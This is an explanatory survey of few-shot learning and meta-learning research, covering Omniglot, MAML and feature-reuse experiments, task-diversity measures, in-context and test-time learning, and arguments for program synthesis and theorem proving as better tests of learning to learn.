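# Few-Shot Learning as a Test of General Intelligence: The Case for Program Synthesis and Theorem Proving

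## What are few-shot learning and learning to learn?

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of examples. Someone who has seen a single Segway can usually recognise the next one, whereas the standard image-recognition systems of the 2010s needed tens or hundreds of labelled pictures to do the same. Learning to learn, or meta-learning, means using experience of many tasks to learn new ones faster. The two are related because a few examples rarely determine what the task is, so the learner must also rely on a prior, meaning whatever it has built in or favours before it sees the examples. Experience of earlier tasks can supply that prior.

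Both ideas bear on general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones (definitions vary). A system can score well on familiar problems by storing many answers. A test that sets a new task and allows only a few examples should be harder to pass that way, and some researchers, including François Chollet, have proposed measuring intelligence by the ability to acquire new skills. Between about 2019 and 2021, however, researchers found that networks could pass the most popular few-shot tests, which used image classification, with almost no learning at test time. Some of them suggested writing programs and proving theorems as better tests.

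### One new letter

Much of the interest in few-shot learning goes back to Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum presented in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They took the characters from omniglot.com, a website covering living and historical scripts, and asked people online to draw them, recording the pen strokes as well as the finished images.

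In the main test, a participant sees one image of an unfamiliar character, then picks the matching character from 20 in the same alphabet, all written by another person. Random guessing gives an error rate of 95%. The forty people tested had an average error rate of 4.5%. A convolutional network, the usual kind of neural network for images, had an error rate of 13.5% after training on characters from 30 other alphabets, and a network optimised for this one-shot task had an error rate of 8.0%.

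Bayesian Program Learning, the model Lake and colleagues developed, had an error rate of 3.3%. It represents a character as a small program for drawing a series of pen strokes. Each stroke is composed of simpler movements, and relations specify where one stroke begins on another. Given a new character, the model searches for the programs most likely to have produced the image, then checks which of the 20 candidates those programs explain best. It learns to learn by estimating from the 30 background alphabets which movements and relations are common. When Lake and colleagues disabled part of this learning, the error rate rose to 11.0%. When they allowed only one stroke per character, it rose to 14.0%.

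Error rates were only part of the case for treating this as a mark of intelligence. From one example, a person can also draw a new version of the letter, divide it into strokes, or invent another letter that would fit the alphabet. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) compared the small amount of data people need with the datasets then driving progress in AI. ImageNet, the standard collection for object recognition, has about 1,200 pictures for each of 1,000 classes, and systems learning an Atari video game typically got 900 hours of play, while a person needs minutes.

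Both the participants and the model had relevant knowledge before they saw the "one example". The participants had years of reading and writing experience, and the model had knowledge of how pens make letters, some of it built in by hand, which the researchers acknowledged was controversial. They tried to make the background experience more like a person's by cutting it from 30 alphabets to five. On each of two such selections, their model still had an error rate of about 4%, while the convolutional network's rose above 22%. This is decent evidence that the right prior knowledge can substitute for a lot of data. It also means that a one-shot score is hard to interpret without knowing what prior knowledge the learner had.

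### Training on whole tasks

The Omniglot test is a case of N-way K-shot classification, in which a learner is given K labelled examples of each of N new classes. In a 5-way 1-shot task with photographs, for example, a network might receive one picture each of a heron, a teapot, a cello, a lighthouse and a Segway, labelled 1 to 5. These five pictures are the support set. The network then receives the query set, which contains more pictures of the same five classes without labels, and has to label each one. Random guessing gets 20% right on average. In a 5-way 5-shot task, the support set would contain 25 pictures.

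Meta-learning uses a whole task of this kind, often called an episode, as a training example, much as ordinary training uses a single picture. During meta-training, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over many episodes so that it does better on the query sets. During meta-testing, the network is given episodes built from classes that did not appear in any earlier episode. MiniImagenet, one of the two image benchmarks that Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) used in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, has 64 classes for training, 12 for validation and 24 for the final test. Five classes can be chosen from 64 in more than 7.6 million ways, so a fairly small set of pictures yields a very large number of tasks. However, the final test changes only the classes, and the task is still to sort photographs into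 five groups, which the network was trained on throughout.

Finn and colleagues designed MAML to work for any model that learns by gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting weights in the direction that reduces error. MAML searches for starting weights from which a few such adjustments are enough to learn a new task. Here, θ denotes the starting weights and L denotes the loss, a number that measures error on a task.

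1. Draw a batch of training tasks.
2. For each task, compute the loss on the support set and take a gradient step away from θ. The adapted weights are θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where α sets the size of the step. This is the inner loop, and it adapts the network to one task.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights, L(θ′), on fresh examples from the same task.
4. Add these losses up over the batch and change the starting weights to reduce the total: θ ← θ − β∇ΣL(θ′), with the gradient taken with respect to θ and with β as another step size. This is the outer loop.
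5. Return to the first step with a new batch.

The outer loop therefore scores a starting point only by how well the network does after adapting from it. In meta-testing, the outer loop no longer updates θ. The network starts from the final θ from meta-training, takes a few inner-loop steps on the new task's support set, and makes predictions for the queries.

A toy experiment in the same paper shows this more clearly than the image results. Each task was a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase, and the network had to reproduce the curve from a few points on it. A network trained on all the waves in the ordinary way did badly, because different waves had given it contradictory outputs for the same input, and five points were too few to correct this. The MAML network could fit a new wave from five points, even in the half of the range where it had been given none. It had evidently learned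 from the earlier tasks that the curves are periodic, and it used the points to identify the new curve.

On images, MAML was 98.7% accurate in 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks and 48.7% accurate on MiniImagenet, compared with 28.9% for conventional fine-tuning. Its error rate in 20-way Omniglot tasks was 4.2%, similar to people's, but people were tested on a harder version, as Lake and colleagues pointed out in 2019. The version used for MAML mixes characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and supplies the equivalent of 4,800 background characters (three quarters of them rotated copies) instead of 964. A comparable method, the prototypical network, had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier version and 13.7% when Lake and colleagues ran it on the original.

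Finn and colleagues described two possible accounts of what MAML learns. Meta-training might produce internal features that suit many tasks, so that a new task requires little more than a change to the final layer. Or it might produce weights so sensitive to the task that a small change to them greatly alters the network's behaviour. Only the second involves much learning at test time, and later experiments showed that MAML networks hardly adapt on image tests.

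### Few-shot learning without changing the weights

A model can adapt to a new task without changing its weights. A tutorial by the research institute RBC Borealis describes sequence methods, in which a network reads the labelled examples in the support set one after another, then an unlabelled query, and predicts the query's label. The weights stay fixed after meta-training, so the network stores what it learns about the new task only in its internal activity as it reads. In *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) trace this idea to work that long predates large language models and note that it is now usually called in-context learning.

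Both the name and a shift in what "few-shot" means come from OpenAI's work on language models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. To give it a task, they wrote a prompt containing examples, such as English phrases with their French translations, followed by a phrase for the model to translate. They called this few-shot learning when the prompt contained as many demonstrations as would fit (typically 10 to 100), one-shot when it contained a single demonstration, and zero-shot when it contained only an instruction. They did not update the weights in any of these settings. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and larger models tended to gain more from them.

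Brown and colleagues kept the two loops, with pre-training as the outer loop and reading the prompt as the inner one, but they had no curated set of training tasks. Finn's group knew exactly which classes their network had trained on and could hold back 24 others for testing. Nobody listed the tasks implicit in GPT-3's training text, so a tester cannot assume that a task is new to the model. Brown and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the model learned new tasks "from scratch" when it read the examples or recognised tasks it had learned in training, and they thought the answer probably varied by task. Translation must be learned in training, whereas unscrambling the letters of a word, or using a made-up word after reading its definition, seemed more likely to be learned from the prompt. They added, fairly, that it is not clear what people learn from scratch either, but that doesn't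 make the scores easier to interpret.

In test-time training, the model updates its weights on the examples of the task it is being tested on, makes its prediction, and does not carry the update over to other tasks. In-context learning does not change the weights, even temporarily. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, combined the two methods on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid.

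A puzzle has only two to seven example pairs to train on, so the researchers created more training data from them. They made miniature puzzles by using one pair as the question and the rest as examples, repeating this for every pair. Then they rotated and flipped the grids and swapped their colours, which leaves the underlying pattern intact. They trained a separate set of add-on weights for each puzzle on the resulting small dataset. In a sample of 80 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a model with one billion weights from 5% to 29%. When the model trained on individual pairs instead of miniature puzzles, it solved over a third fewer puzzles. A version with eight billion weights reached 53.0% on the full public validation set.

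This procedure closely resembles MAML's inner loop, but no outer loop had selected the starting weights for how well they would respond to these particular steps. Akyürek and colleagues had, however, first fine-tuned the model on synthetic puzzles of the same general sort. The jump from 5% to 29% is still good evidence of adaptation, because both figures come from the same fine-tuned model with the same examples in its prompt. Researchers were still working out how the earlier fine-tuning and the adaptation contribute in October 2026, when the controlled study *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) appeared.

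### Programs and proofs

Program synthesis is the task of finding a program that meets a specification. The specification can be a description in words or a list of constraints, but often it is just a few examples of inputs with their correct outputs. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) gives a small example in which 3 goes to 9, 5 goes to 25, and 9 goes to 81. A solver who answers 100 when given 10 has probably understood the pattern, but one who writes P(x) = x² has produced a program that anyone can read and run on any number.

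The format carries over easily from image classification. The example pairs are the support set, and the tester holds back further inputs as the query set. The program passes if it reproduces every example exactly and gives the right outputs for the hidden inputs. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, call the problem "a very general form of few-shot inductive inference". With the five photographs, the answer came from a short list, but in a general-purpose programming language it could in principle be any computable function. Commercial products have narrowed that range a great deal. Flash Fill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column from an example or two, searches a small language designed for editing text.

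A formal proof is a proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Lean is such a language, and also an ordinary programming language. Here is a complete theorem in it, with its proof, adapted from the example that opens Gawley (2026), *Curry Howard Correspondence*:

`theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (h : P → Q) (k : Q → R) (p : P) : R := k (h p)`

Everything before the `:=` is the statement that, for any propositions P, Q and R, if P implies Q, Q implies R, and P is true, then R is true. The proof after it applies h to p to get Q, then applies k to the result to get R. Unlike a program to infer, a theorem to prove comes with no examples. Its statement is the full specification, so a proof that Lean accepts cannot fail on hidden cases.

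The same expression, `k (h p)`, is also a program that runs `h` on `p` and passes the output to `k`. This is an instance of the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which a proposition corresponds to a type (a description of the kind of thing a program produces) and a proof of the proposition corresponds to a program of that type. Checking a proof therefore amounts to checking that a program has the right type. The correspondence relates finished proofs to finished programs, and does not show whether a system that is good at finding one will be good at finding the other.

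## Why do image-classification tests reveal so little about learning to learn?

A network can do well on an N-way K-shot test either by changing a great deal as it learns from the support set or by starting with features that already separate the new classes. The score does not show which happened. From 2019 onwards, several groups ran experiments to find out, and on the standard image tests most of the evidence suggested that the networks were relying on features they already had.

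### A frozen network and a simple classifier

In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared meta-learning with a baseline that uses no episodes. They trained a network on all the training classes at once, as in ordinary image classification, then froze everything except the final layer. The frozen part turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. For each test task, they trained a new final layer on the features of the support set. In a second version, Baseline++, the final layer classifies a picture by the angle between its features and a stored direction for each class, which pushes the network to give pictures of the same class similar features.

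"A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification" compared a plain baseline and a variant, Baseline++, with four meta-learning methods, including MAML and prototypical networks, using the same four-layer network for all of them. In 5-way 1-shot tasks on MiniImagenet, the plain baseline was 42.1% accurate and Baseline++ 48.2%, while the meta-learners ranged from 44.4% to 49.3%. With five examples per class, Baseline++ came within 0.2 points of the best meta-learner. The plain baseline had looked much weaker in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had trained it without the usual cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each picture. Leaving out these copies lowered its accuracy by about six points in 1-shot tasks and eight in 5-shot tasks.

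Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) got better results from the same idea in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. They trained a larger, 12-layer network to tell apart all 64 training classes in MiniImagenet, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to the features of each support set. Accuracy was 62.0% on 1-shot tasks and 79.6% on 5-shot tasks, compared with 62.6% and 78.6% for MetaOptNet, the strongest earlier meta-learner with a network of that type. When they trained a second copy of the network to imitate the first one's outputs as well as the correct labels, accuracy rose to 64.8% and 82.1%, higher than every method they compared it with. The larger network accounts for part of the lead over MAML's original 1-shot accuracy of 48.7%, but a small four-layer network reached 55.3% with this method.

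An earlier group pre-trained a network and then fine-tuned all of it on each support set, reaching 57.7% accuracy on 1-shot tasks. Tian and colleagues used the same architecture but kept the network frozen, and got 61.1%, so more adaptation seems to have lowered accuracy. They also trained a network on the MiniImagenet pictures without labels, and its features gave 56.1%, against 57.6% for a comparable network trained with labels. Good features evidently did not depend on training in episodes, and depended little on labels.

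One explanation is that the classes are mutually exclusive, even between tasks. A picture of a heron has the same correct class in every episode, so the episodes can be merged into one large classification problem, and a network that solves it has features that also work for the small ones. Photographs rarely leave the task ambiguous, even when the class is new. In Finn's toy experiment with sine waves, by contrast, no single function could fit all the waves, so the network needed the support set to identify which wave it had to fit.

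### MAML with most of the inner loop removed

These baselines show that a network can pass the tests without adapting much, but they do not show what MAML itself does. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained MAML on MiniImagenet as usual and then, at test time, stopped the inner loop from updating some layers.

The final layer has to adapt for the trivial reason that its first output may stand for "dog" in one episode and "airplane" in the next. The interesting question is whether the layers below it need to change. The table gives accuracy on 5-way tasks for four arrangements.

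| What adapts to the new task | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Final layer only, at test time | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Final layer only, in training and at test time | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing | 48.0% | 62.2% |

The third arrangement, which they named ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), also beat MAML on Omniglot, with 96.2% against 93.7% in 20-way 1-shot tasks, and matched or beat it on three simulated control problems. In the fourth, they trained with ANIL and then discarded the final layer. The system labelled each query by comparing its features with those of the support pictures, without changing any weights. Even early in training, the lower layers depended little on the inner loop. Freezing them after 10,000 of the 30,000 training steps hardly affected accuracy.

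The outer loop did improve accuracy in these experiments. Raghu and colleagues trained the same network as an ordinary classifier and labelled queries by comparing features. This gave 39.7% accuracy in 1-shot tasks, compared with 48.4% for MAML's features and 32.9% for those of an untrained network. The result seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' success with ordinary training. The most likely explanation is that the two groups used different networks, training recipes and final classifiers. Changing only the classifier, from logistic regression to a nearest-neighbour rule, lowered 5-shot accuracy from 78.3% to 70.0% in Tian's experiments. In both studies, though, the network solved new tasks with features it had already learned.

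Feature reuse is still learning to learn in the broad sense, since experience of 64 classes makes the next five easier to learn. But the tests hardly measure whether a system can learn something that its existing features do not capture. Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they trained on MiniImagenet and tested on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. In 5-shot tasks, the plain baseline was 65.6% accurate, prototypical networks 62.0% and MAML 51.3%. MAML improved substantially when they let it take 100 gradient steps on each support set instead of a few. So adaptation mattered more on unfamiliar material, and meta-training had not prepared the network well for it. Chen's group attributed this to the training episodes, which all came from one dataset.

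### Are the benchmarks to blame?

Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, argued that Raghu's finding depends heavily on the data. If no training task requires new features, MAML's training does not favor starting weights from which the features change easily. They therefore designed tasks that should require the features to change, and measured how far the network's internal representation moved.

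Their measure, dCCA, is a distance derived from canonical correlation analysis. To compute it for one layer:

1. Run the same inputs through the network before and after adaptation, and record the activity of every neuron in the layer.
2. Find the weighted combination of neurons before adaptation, and the weighted combination after it, whose activities correlate most strongly.
3. Repeat this for further combinations and average the correlations. The average, CCA, runs from 0 to 1.
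4. Subtract it from 1, so that dCCA = 1 − CCA.

A value near 0 means that the layer represents much the same information as before, perhaps with the neurons mixed differently, while a value near 1 means that the two sets of activities have almost no linear relationship. Miranda and colleagues called the amount of change the "degree of meta-learning". Raghu's results on MiniImagenet correspond to a dCCA of 0.1 ± 0.02, and the 2021 study used the top of that range, 0.12, as the baseline to exceed.

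Each of their synthetic tasks is to reproduce a function from a few points, with inputs between −1 and 1. They created each function by filling a four-layer network with random weights, with standard deviation σ₁ in the first three layers and σ₂ = 1 in the last. Raising σ₁ makes the tasks differ more in the layers that compute features. The MAML network has the same four-layer shape, so in principle it can match any of the functions, but only by changing its lower layers.

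The network's dCCA was above 0.12 on every one of more than sixteen such benchmarks. In one case with 200 training functions, it was 0.36 ± 0.12. That network also showed meta-overfitting, meaning that its error on the training functions kept falling while its error on new functions rose. The same thing happened in over 30 experiments with a fixed set of functions, and MiniImagenet showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 20 to 30 percentage points between training and validation accuracy. With an unlimited number of tasks, the gap vanished and dCCA was 0.44 ± 0.11. The researchers concluded that meta-learning was being applied to the wrong benchmarks and named program synthesis and theorem proving among the domains to try instead.

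The experiments show that MAML does not have to reuse its features. With the same algorithm but different tasks, the representation changed several times as much. The experiments give much weaker support to the paper's claim that these benchmarks "require meta-learning".

The 2021 argument relies on dCCA, which measures how much a representation changes, but a changed representation is not necessarily a better one. Raghu and colleagues compared MAML networks trained from different random starting points and found an average CCA similarity of only 0.51, or a dCCA of 0.49, although the networks were about equally accurate. Networks that perform equally well can therefore differ by slightly more than the averages of 0.36 and 0.44 on the synthetic tasks. The overfitted networks in the 2021 study also had a dCCA above 0.12, so a large change can accompany poor results on new tasks. Raghu's freezing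 test would have been more direct. If freezing the lower layers ruined performance on the synthetic functions, the changes in those layers would clearly be useful.

The figure of 0.12 is not a very good point of comparison for the synthetic tasks. It comes from a convolutional network that classifies photographs, whereas the synthetic tasks use a fully connected network that predicts numbers. Some of the difference in dCCA may come from the change of network or the switch from classification to regression.

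When Miranda and colleagues increased the number of inner adaptation steps from 1 to 32, neither dCCA nor the error on new tasks changed much. Perhaps all the useful learning happened in the first step. But if dCCA tracks how much a network learns about a task, we would like to see it rise, and the error fall, as the network trains on the task for longer. The researchers found the result "somewhat surprising" and called for more experiments.

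The comparison between limited and unlimited tasks changes the type of function as well as the number of tasks. The 200 functions came from random networks, while the unlimited supply consisted of sine waves like those in the original MAML paper. More tasks quite plausibly reduce overfitting, as more data usually does, but the sine waves may simply be easier to learn. The two dCCA ranges also overlap (0.24 to 0.48 and 0.33 to 0.55), so they give little support to the claim that unlimited tasks raise the degree of meta-learning.

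The problem may lie partly in MAML as well as in the benchmarks. The algorithm BOIL does the reverse of ANIL by holding the final layer fixed in the inner loop, so the lower layers have to adapt. As Miranda and colleagues acknowledge, it outperformed MAML both on ordinary image tests and on tests that switch datasets. *Meta-ticket* (2022), a later paper on few-shot learning, concludes from BOIL's results across datasets that "feature reuse in MAML may be suboptimal". Image tests evidently leave some room for useful adaptation that MAML doesn't exploit.

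### Does variety favour meta-learning?

If the benchmarks are at fault, it should be possible to say what they lack. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, suggested that the tasks are too alike, and defined a diversity coefficient to measure this:

div(B) = E[d(F₁, F₂)]

Here B is a benchmark, F₁ and F₂ are numerical summaries of two different tasks drawn from it, d is the cosine distance between the summaries, and E is the average over many pairs of tasks. Each summary estimates how sensitive the predictions of a fixed "probe" network are to each of its weights, after its final layer has been fitted to the task. Formally, it is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Tasks that depend on the same weights get similar summaries, so the distance between them is small.

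They drew 500 tasks from each benchmark, which gives 124,750 pairs, and used four probes. MiniImagenet scored between 0.06 and 0.12, and CIFAR-FS, another popular benchmark of small photographs, scored between 0.06 and 0.10. They considered these scores low because the scale runs from 0 to 1, but the scores are hard to judge without knowing what a varied benchmark would score. In their follow-up a year later, the image benchmarks they classed as highly diverse scored only 0.17 to 0.19.

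They also compared MAML with the frozen-network method, using the same architecture and optimiser and training every model until it stopped improving. In 5-way 5-shot tasks on MiniImagenet, MAML was 62.4% accurate and the frozen network with logistic regression was 60.1% accurate, a difference within the margin of error. The two methods also performed about equally well when the researchers varied the size of the network. These results weaken the claim that frozen features are better than meta-learning, but not the claim that they are good enough for the test.

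Miranda and colleagues made synthetic tasks in which a network had to identify which of several bell-curve distributions a point came from. As they increased the diversity coefficient, the frozen-network method gained an advantage over MAML. This first evidence went against the natural prediction that meta-learning should gain the advantage as tasks become more varied.

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, then ran the comparison on 21 few-shot benchmarks and found a weak version of the predicted pattern. They reported results as Cohen's d, the difference in average accuracy divided by the pooled standard deviation, for which 0.2 is conventionally considered small. On the less diverse benchmarks, pre-training with frozen features won 20 comparisons, MAML won 19, and one was a tie. On the more diverse ones, MAML won 18, pre-training won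 six, and 18 were ties. Excluding ties, the average effect was 0.09 in favour of pre-training on the less diverse benchmarks and 0.105 in favour of MAML on the more diverse ones.

Even this probably overstates the case for diversity. One benchmark, run with eight sizes of network, accounted for 16 of the 42 comparisons in the diverse group and half of MAML's 18 wins. The largest differences appeared in the less diverse group, where pre-training led by as much as 1.3 standard deviations on a collection of textures and MAML led by about 1.0 on aircraft and birds. Something other than the diversity coefficient must determine which method does better on a particular dataset.

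More recent work has challenged the fairness of such comparisons on other grounds. A network that learns to separate all the training classes at once needs labels that distinguish every class from every other, whereas an episode needs only labels that separate its own few classes. *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) therefore limits the label information for both methods and proves that, under this condition, meta-learning has a tighter upper bound on its error on new tasks. A tighter bound does not ensure a lower error in practice. The argument also matters most when labels are scarce or absent, so the paper recommends meta-learning for unsupervised tasks. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025) examines the dispute using crop identification from remote-sensing data, on the view that the better method may depend on how diverse the data are. The subtitle of *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*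 (2026), "A Critical Examination of Pre-Training Assumptions", suggests that the dispute was still unsettled by September 2026.

Most of this debate is about which kind of training gives higher accuracy. Even if one kind clearly did, accuracy would still not measure how much a system learns at test time.

### Harder image tests

Image-classification tests can be made more demanding. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten image collections, including birds, fungi, aircraft, textures, sketches and traffic signs. Each episode draws its classes from a single collection, but the number of classes ranges from 5 to 50, and some classes have more examples than others. Two of the collections are not used in training. Within ImageNet, the test classes are all kinds of device and the training classes include no devices, so a model can rely less on familiarity with similar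 objects.

Ordinary training was competitive with meta-learning. Among seven methods trained only on ImageNet, a baseline that fine-tunes a conventionally trained network came third on average. On traffic signs, a collection kept out of training, it was 66.8% accurate, compared with 50.9% for the best meta-learner. Triantafillou and colleagues also isolated the effect of episodes by training networks in the ordinary way and applying a meta-learner's procedure only at test time. Training on episodes usually helped a little when the data came from ImageNet alone. With training data from all the available collections, it often gave no benefit and sometimes made performance worse.

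The following year, Tian and colleagues tested their frozen network on Meta-Dataset. After training on ImageNet alone, it beat the best earlier results on nine of the ten collections, with an average accuracy of 68.0% against 60.9%. On traffic signs it reached 77.5%. Meta-Dataset is more realistic than MiniImagenet and shows better how far features transfer, but a network can still do well on it without changing those features.

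Most researchers had adopted the easier form of Omniglot by 2019, when Lake's group published a progress report on the test, and *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* observed that this was still the case in 2021. Lake's group called for more work on the version with only five background alphabets, on which their own stroke-based model had done nearly as well as with 30. A prototypical network's error rate rose to about 30% on that version, so the additional training data had obscured much of the difference between the two approaches.

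The full challenge goes beyond classification and sets a single model five tasks: recognising a new letter, redrawing it, dividing it into strokes, and inventing letters with or without an alphabet to match. For the drawing tasks, judges try to tell the model's work from a person's, and the model does best if they are right only half the time. With the stroke-based model, judges were right 52% of the time for new examples of a character and 49% of the time for new letters for an alphabet. As of the 2019 report, no newer algorithm had attempted all five tasks. Features that separate a character from 19 others may be enough to recognise it, but drawing it also requires knowing what its parts are and how they fit together.

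## What is the argument for using program synthesis and theorem proving instead?

People draw an unfamiliar letter by combining known parts in a new way. They write programs and prove theorems the same way, and they also keep the parts that turn out to be useful. A programmer who has written a function for sorting lists calls it by name from then on, and a mathematician who has proved a lemma cites it instead of proving it again. These named, general pieces are abstractions, and people can build further abstractions from them.

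In 2021, Miranda and colleagues wrote in a short appendix that program synthesis and theorem proving had high potential as tests because people create higher-level abstractions in these domains, then combine and reuse them, which suggests that meta-learning might be taking place. This was a conjecture, since all their experiments used photographs or numerical functions, and they listed tests on programs and proofs as future work.

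### The argument in steps

The appendix gives the argument in a single sentence, so some of the steps below are implicit in the original.

1. A test of learning to learn should be hard to pass with features the system already has.
2. When people write programs and prove theorems, they create abstractions, combine them and reuse them on later problems.
3. Creating an abstraction on one problem and using it to solve later ones faster is a form of learning to learn.
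4. A machine that succeeds at programs or proofs must also create and reuse abstractions.
5. Success at programs or proofs is therefore evidence that a machine has learned to learn.

The argument also assumes that the ability to learn general skills rapidly is at the core of general intelligence, as *Establishing the foundations of Meta-learning* (Miranda, 2020) states.

Premise 4 is the weakest. People reuse abstractions partly because they have small working memories and get bored, and a machine may not need them. For example, a SAT solver settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a well-known open question, with a 200-terabyte proof. SAT solvers decide whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and this one did not need to invent a general concept or carry one over from earlier problems. A machine can also succeed with abstractions that people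 have already written and stored in a library, which shows that it can reuse abstractions but not that it can create them.

A weaker version of premise 4 is easier to defend. With limited computing time and a long series of related problems, a machine that stores reusable pieces will probably do better than one that starts from scratch on each problem. Experiments can test this only if they use such a series. If the problems are unrelated and scored separately, a machine can't create an abstraction on one and benefit from it on the next.

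### Programs that extrapolate

Alet, Lopez-Contreras and colleagues made a similar proposal in *Measuring few-shot extrapolation and program induction* (2020), but did not base it on how people work. They were interested in extrapolation, meaning correct answers outside the range of the examples. A neural network can learn a complicated function, but it usually needs many examples and becomes unreliable beyond them. By contrast, someone who infers the program "reverse the list" from two lists of four numbers can apply it to a list of four thousand. However, nobody knew how to search efficiently for complicated programs. A revised abstract, *Measuring few-shot extrapolation with program induction*, adds that some of the most popular meta-learning benchmarks require neither significant adaptation to each task nor features that extrapolate beyond the training data.

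To make the tasks realistic, they are built from short stretches of code cut from working solutions on Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. Running each complete solution on test inputs gives the values that go into and come out of each stretch. Ten of these input-output pairs form the support set and ten form the query set. In about 30% of the tasks, the code contains loops or conditions that can require up to ten times as many operations on a query as on the examples.

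Five people with some school experience of C++, the language of the solutions, tried 30 of the simpler tasks, and each solved between 14 and 19. A basic meta-learning network, tested on tasks with one integer input and one integer output, got 19% of the answers right, compared with 11% for always answering 0. The only test task it solved completely was "return 0", although it had solved 65% of its training tasks. What it learned from earlier tasks evidently did not transfer to new ones the way image features transfer between sets of photographs. But the low score alone does not show that the tasks are a good measure of learning to learn, because they could be too hard for a weak system.

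*A large-scale benchmark for few-shot program induction and synthesis* (Alet, Lopez-Contreras and colleagues, 2021) gives stronger evidence about extrapolation. It presents more than 200,000 tasks and compares two ways of training the same kind of language model. One model wrote a program from the examples, and a computer ran it on the queries. The other predicted each output directly. With ten examples and a description of the competition problem, the program-writing model solved 45.6% of the tasks and the direct model solved 25.9%, where solving a task means getting all ten hidden answers right. On tasks whose answer is a list, string or other collection, the figures were 31.3% and 1.0%. The program-writing model generated ten candidates and kept the one that best fitted the examples, but this advantage accounts for only part of its lead.

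So writing a program seems to help a system go beyond its examples, but it is less clear how much the system learned from them. Doubling the examples from five to ten raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, whereas starting from a model trained on general text raised it by 8.6. The small gain is not necessarily a fault, since Alet and colleagues noted that people's accuracy on an earlier version of the task also levelled off at about five examples. However, the same stretch of code could appear in both training and test competitions with different inputs. Alet and colleagues considered this realistic because programmers often need familiar code in a new setting, but recall may explain part of the score.

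### Mathematics as reasoning in general

Szegedy (2020) argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* that building an autoformalization system is a promising way to get general-purpose reasoning. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into statements and proofs that a computer can check.

In a July 2019 draft with the same title, Szegedy reasoned that anything people can specify precisely counts as mathematics, so mathematical reasoning is reasoning about anything formal, such as a computer chip or a physical model. The areas of mathematics also differ widely, and mathematicians spend years mastering a few of them, so strong results in one area would prove little. But a system that could learn to reason in virtually any area would convincingly demonstrate artificial general intelligence, and could probably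 learn any science once someone had formalised it.

Translating informal mathematics into formal statements matters because so little mathematics has been formalized. A purely formal system would have few problems to train on, and if it explored without guidance, it might develop mathematics that people could not follow. Szegedy also expected translation and proof to improve each other, because a better prover can fill larger gaps in an informal argument and a better translator supplies more statements to prove.

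This argument differs from Miranda's because it concerns breadth and has little to do with learning from a few examples. Szegedy's system could take as long as it needed in each area and would train on as much of human mathematics as it could read, so a system might meet Szegedy's standard and still learn slowly. The step from mathematics to science also assumes that somebody has already formalised the science, but people use much of their intelligence to decide what matters in a messy situation. Szegedy has a partial answer, since a system that formalises ordinary writing has to cope with ambiguity and unstated assumptions.

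The draft also forecasts that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within the next decade. Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, a newsletter article responding to a later form of this prediction, questions whether there is a single "human level" to reach. The translation part of the plan has gone well. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), which Szegedy co-wrote with Wu, Jiang and colleagues, found that language models could perfectly translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems. In slides from February 2026, the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, described the progress in 2025 as "amazing" and gave the completion of a project on the prime number theorem as an example. The first remaining challenge it listed was establishing that a formal statement means the same as the original.

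Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, made a similar case when they applied a language model to formal proofs at OpenAI. They called theorem proving "reasoning-complete", meaning that it very likely requires general and flexible reasoning, so an advance in theorem proving is also an advance in reasoning, and vice versa. This argument infers what a machine must be doing from the nature of the task, which is also the weakness of premise 4.

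### Easy to mark, easy to produce

Programs and proofs also have practical advantages that don't depend on any theory of intelligence. A computer can check the answers, whereas the drawing tasks in the Omniglot challenge rely on human judges. But the check covers only what the tester has specified. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement captures the intended question. Similarly, a program that passes ten hidden tests may fail an eleventh.

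Automatic checking also lets researchers generate new problems, which Polu and Sutskever wanted as training data. Miranda and colleagues wanted an unlimited supply of tasks for another reason, which was that overfitting had disappeared in their experiments when the tasks never ran out. They suggested that compositional tasks, in which a solver combines simple parts into more complex ones, might be ideal because the parts can be reused in an unlimited number of tasks.

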